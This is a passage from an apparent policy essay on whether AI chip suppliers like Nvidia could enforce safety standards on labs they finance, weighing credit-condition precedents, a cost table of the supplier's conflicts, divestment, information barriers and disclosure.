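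If chip suppliers used the same standard, a lab that failed it would have fewer other places to buy chips. Banks that use the Equator Principles try to do this lawfully, according to their website, by sharing a framework while each decides separately what to finance. They rule out any collective boycott. Four chip suppliers could publish a common assessment on the same terms, but because each would decide separately, a lab that failed it might still find one willing to sell.

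A government can close the gap more completely. In 2008 Brazil tightened the requirements for rural credit in the Amazon, including those on environmental compliance, to curb forest clearing. *The Effect of Rural Credit on Deforestation* (Assunção, Gandour and colleagues, 2019) examines the policy, which Cojoianu and colleagues cite as a case in which conditions on credit reduced deforestation. Because the rule came from the state, a farmer could not avoid it just by finding a less strict bank.

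The harder a condition is to escape, the more power it gives the company that sets it, and Nvidia has no public mandate to decide which labs may grow. A supplier could call a rival's research unsafe, or demand changes to a lab's products that have nothing to do with safety. An outside body should therefore write the standard, and the contract should limit the supplier to enforcing it, require the supplier to publish its reasons, and give the lab a right of appeal. The Equator Principles are a poor model for this because their text gives no legal rights to anyone, BankTrack says the banks' association refused to set up a central complaints system, and the association dissolved in 2024.

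In rich democracies such as the United States, the Principles mainly require the borrower to obey national law, though the bank may add conditions. This keeps banks from setting their own environmental rules for the country, but a similar rule for AI would add very little where the law did not already require labs to test their models.

### Reducing the supplier's interest

The other approach is to reduce the supplier's losses from restraint. In the earlier hypothetical $5 billion order, suppose 90% of the delayed chips go to other buyers, the lab's value falls by 5%, and the risk of default rises slightly.

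| Supplier's position | Lost profit on sales | Loss on shares | Added guarantee cost | Total cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% stake and a guarantee | $0.38 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.15 billion | $2.13 billion |
| Stake capped at 1% | $0.38 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.93 billion |
| Shares sold | $0.38 billion | None | $0.15 billion | $0.53 billion |
| Shares sold and a bank takes over the guarantee | $0.38 billion | None | None | $0.38 billion |

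Making a stake passive would not change any of these figures. The supplier would give up its votes and board seats, which would limit its power to push the lab into buying more chips and reduce legal problems. But the financial conflict would remain, because the supplier would lose just as much when the lab's value fell.

A cap on a chipmaker's financial exposure to a lab would reduce the conflict if it covered every kind of exposure. Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) reported that Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord in Ohio. A cap on OpenAI shares alone would not cover that investment or the $105 billion guarantee. A cap would also have drawbacks, because the lab would have to raise more money elsewhere, perhaps from investors with no interest in safety, and the chipmaker would have less to offer in exchange for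 an audit.

Selling the shares removes the largest cost in the table, though Nvidia could not sell them quickly. Nvidia would lose its financial reason as an owner to prevent an accident at the lab, but it would still have reasons as a guarantor and as a seller to the whole industry. It would lose little influence, since its lab shares give it few or no votes. A supplier that sold its shares but kept offering guarantees one phase at a time would keep most of its leverage and have much less of a conflict.

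If a supplier won't sell its stake, it can separate the people who manage its investments from those who decide who gets chips. The delay would still cost the company $2.13 billion, but the staff making the decision would not know or care about the $1.6 billion loss on the shares. The investment team may be the first to notice that a lab is cutting corners, though, and a strict barrier would stop it from telling the sales team. It would be better to let safety concerns through and block only information about share values. The chief executive would still have a conflict of interest, because he or she oversees both teams and answers to shareholders for the total.

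Outside investors can put some distance between Nvidia and the financing. Nvidia plans "independent" financing platforms with firms including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs. The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter* quotes Kress telling analysts "we're not making loans" and reports her saying that independent capital underwrites each deal separately. Those investors will check whether they are likely to be repaid, but they have no more reason than Nvidia to ask about harm to people outside the deal. If Nvidia backs the resale value of the chips, it will also still have money at risk.

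Disclosure is the easiest remedy and would help with the others. Outsiders can't check a cap without seeing the exposure, and a supplier could easily waive a safety condition that nobody else knew about. Nvidia's filings leave large gaps. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* noted that even the tenant's name is blacked out in the published guarantee, although Nvidia had already announced that the tenant was OpenAI. Suppliers and labs have fair reasons to keep prices and technical plans private, and a lab might bargain less freely if its rivals could read the terms. But they could publish the size of each stake and guarantee, any votes or vetoes that come with it, and any safety condition and waiver, without revealing chip prices.
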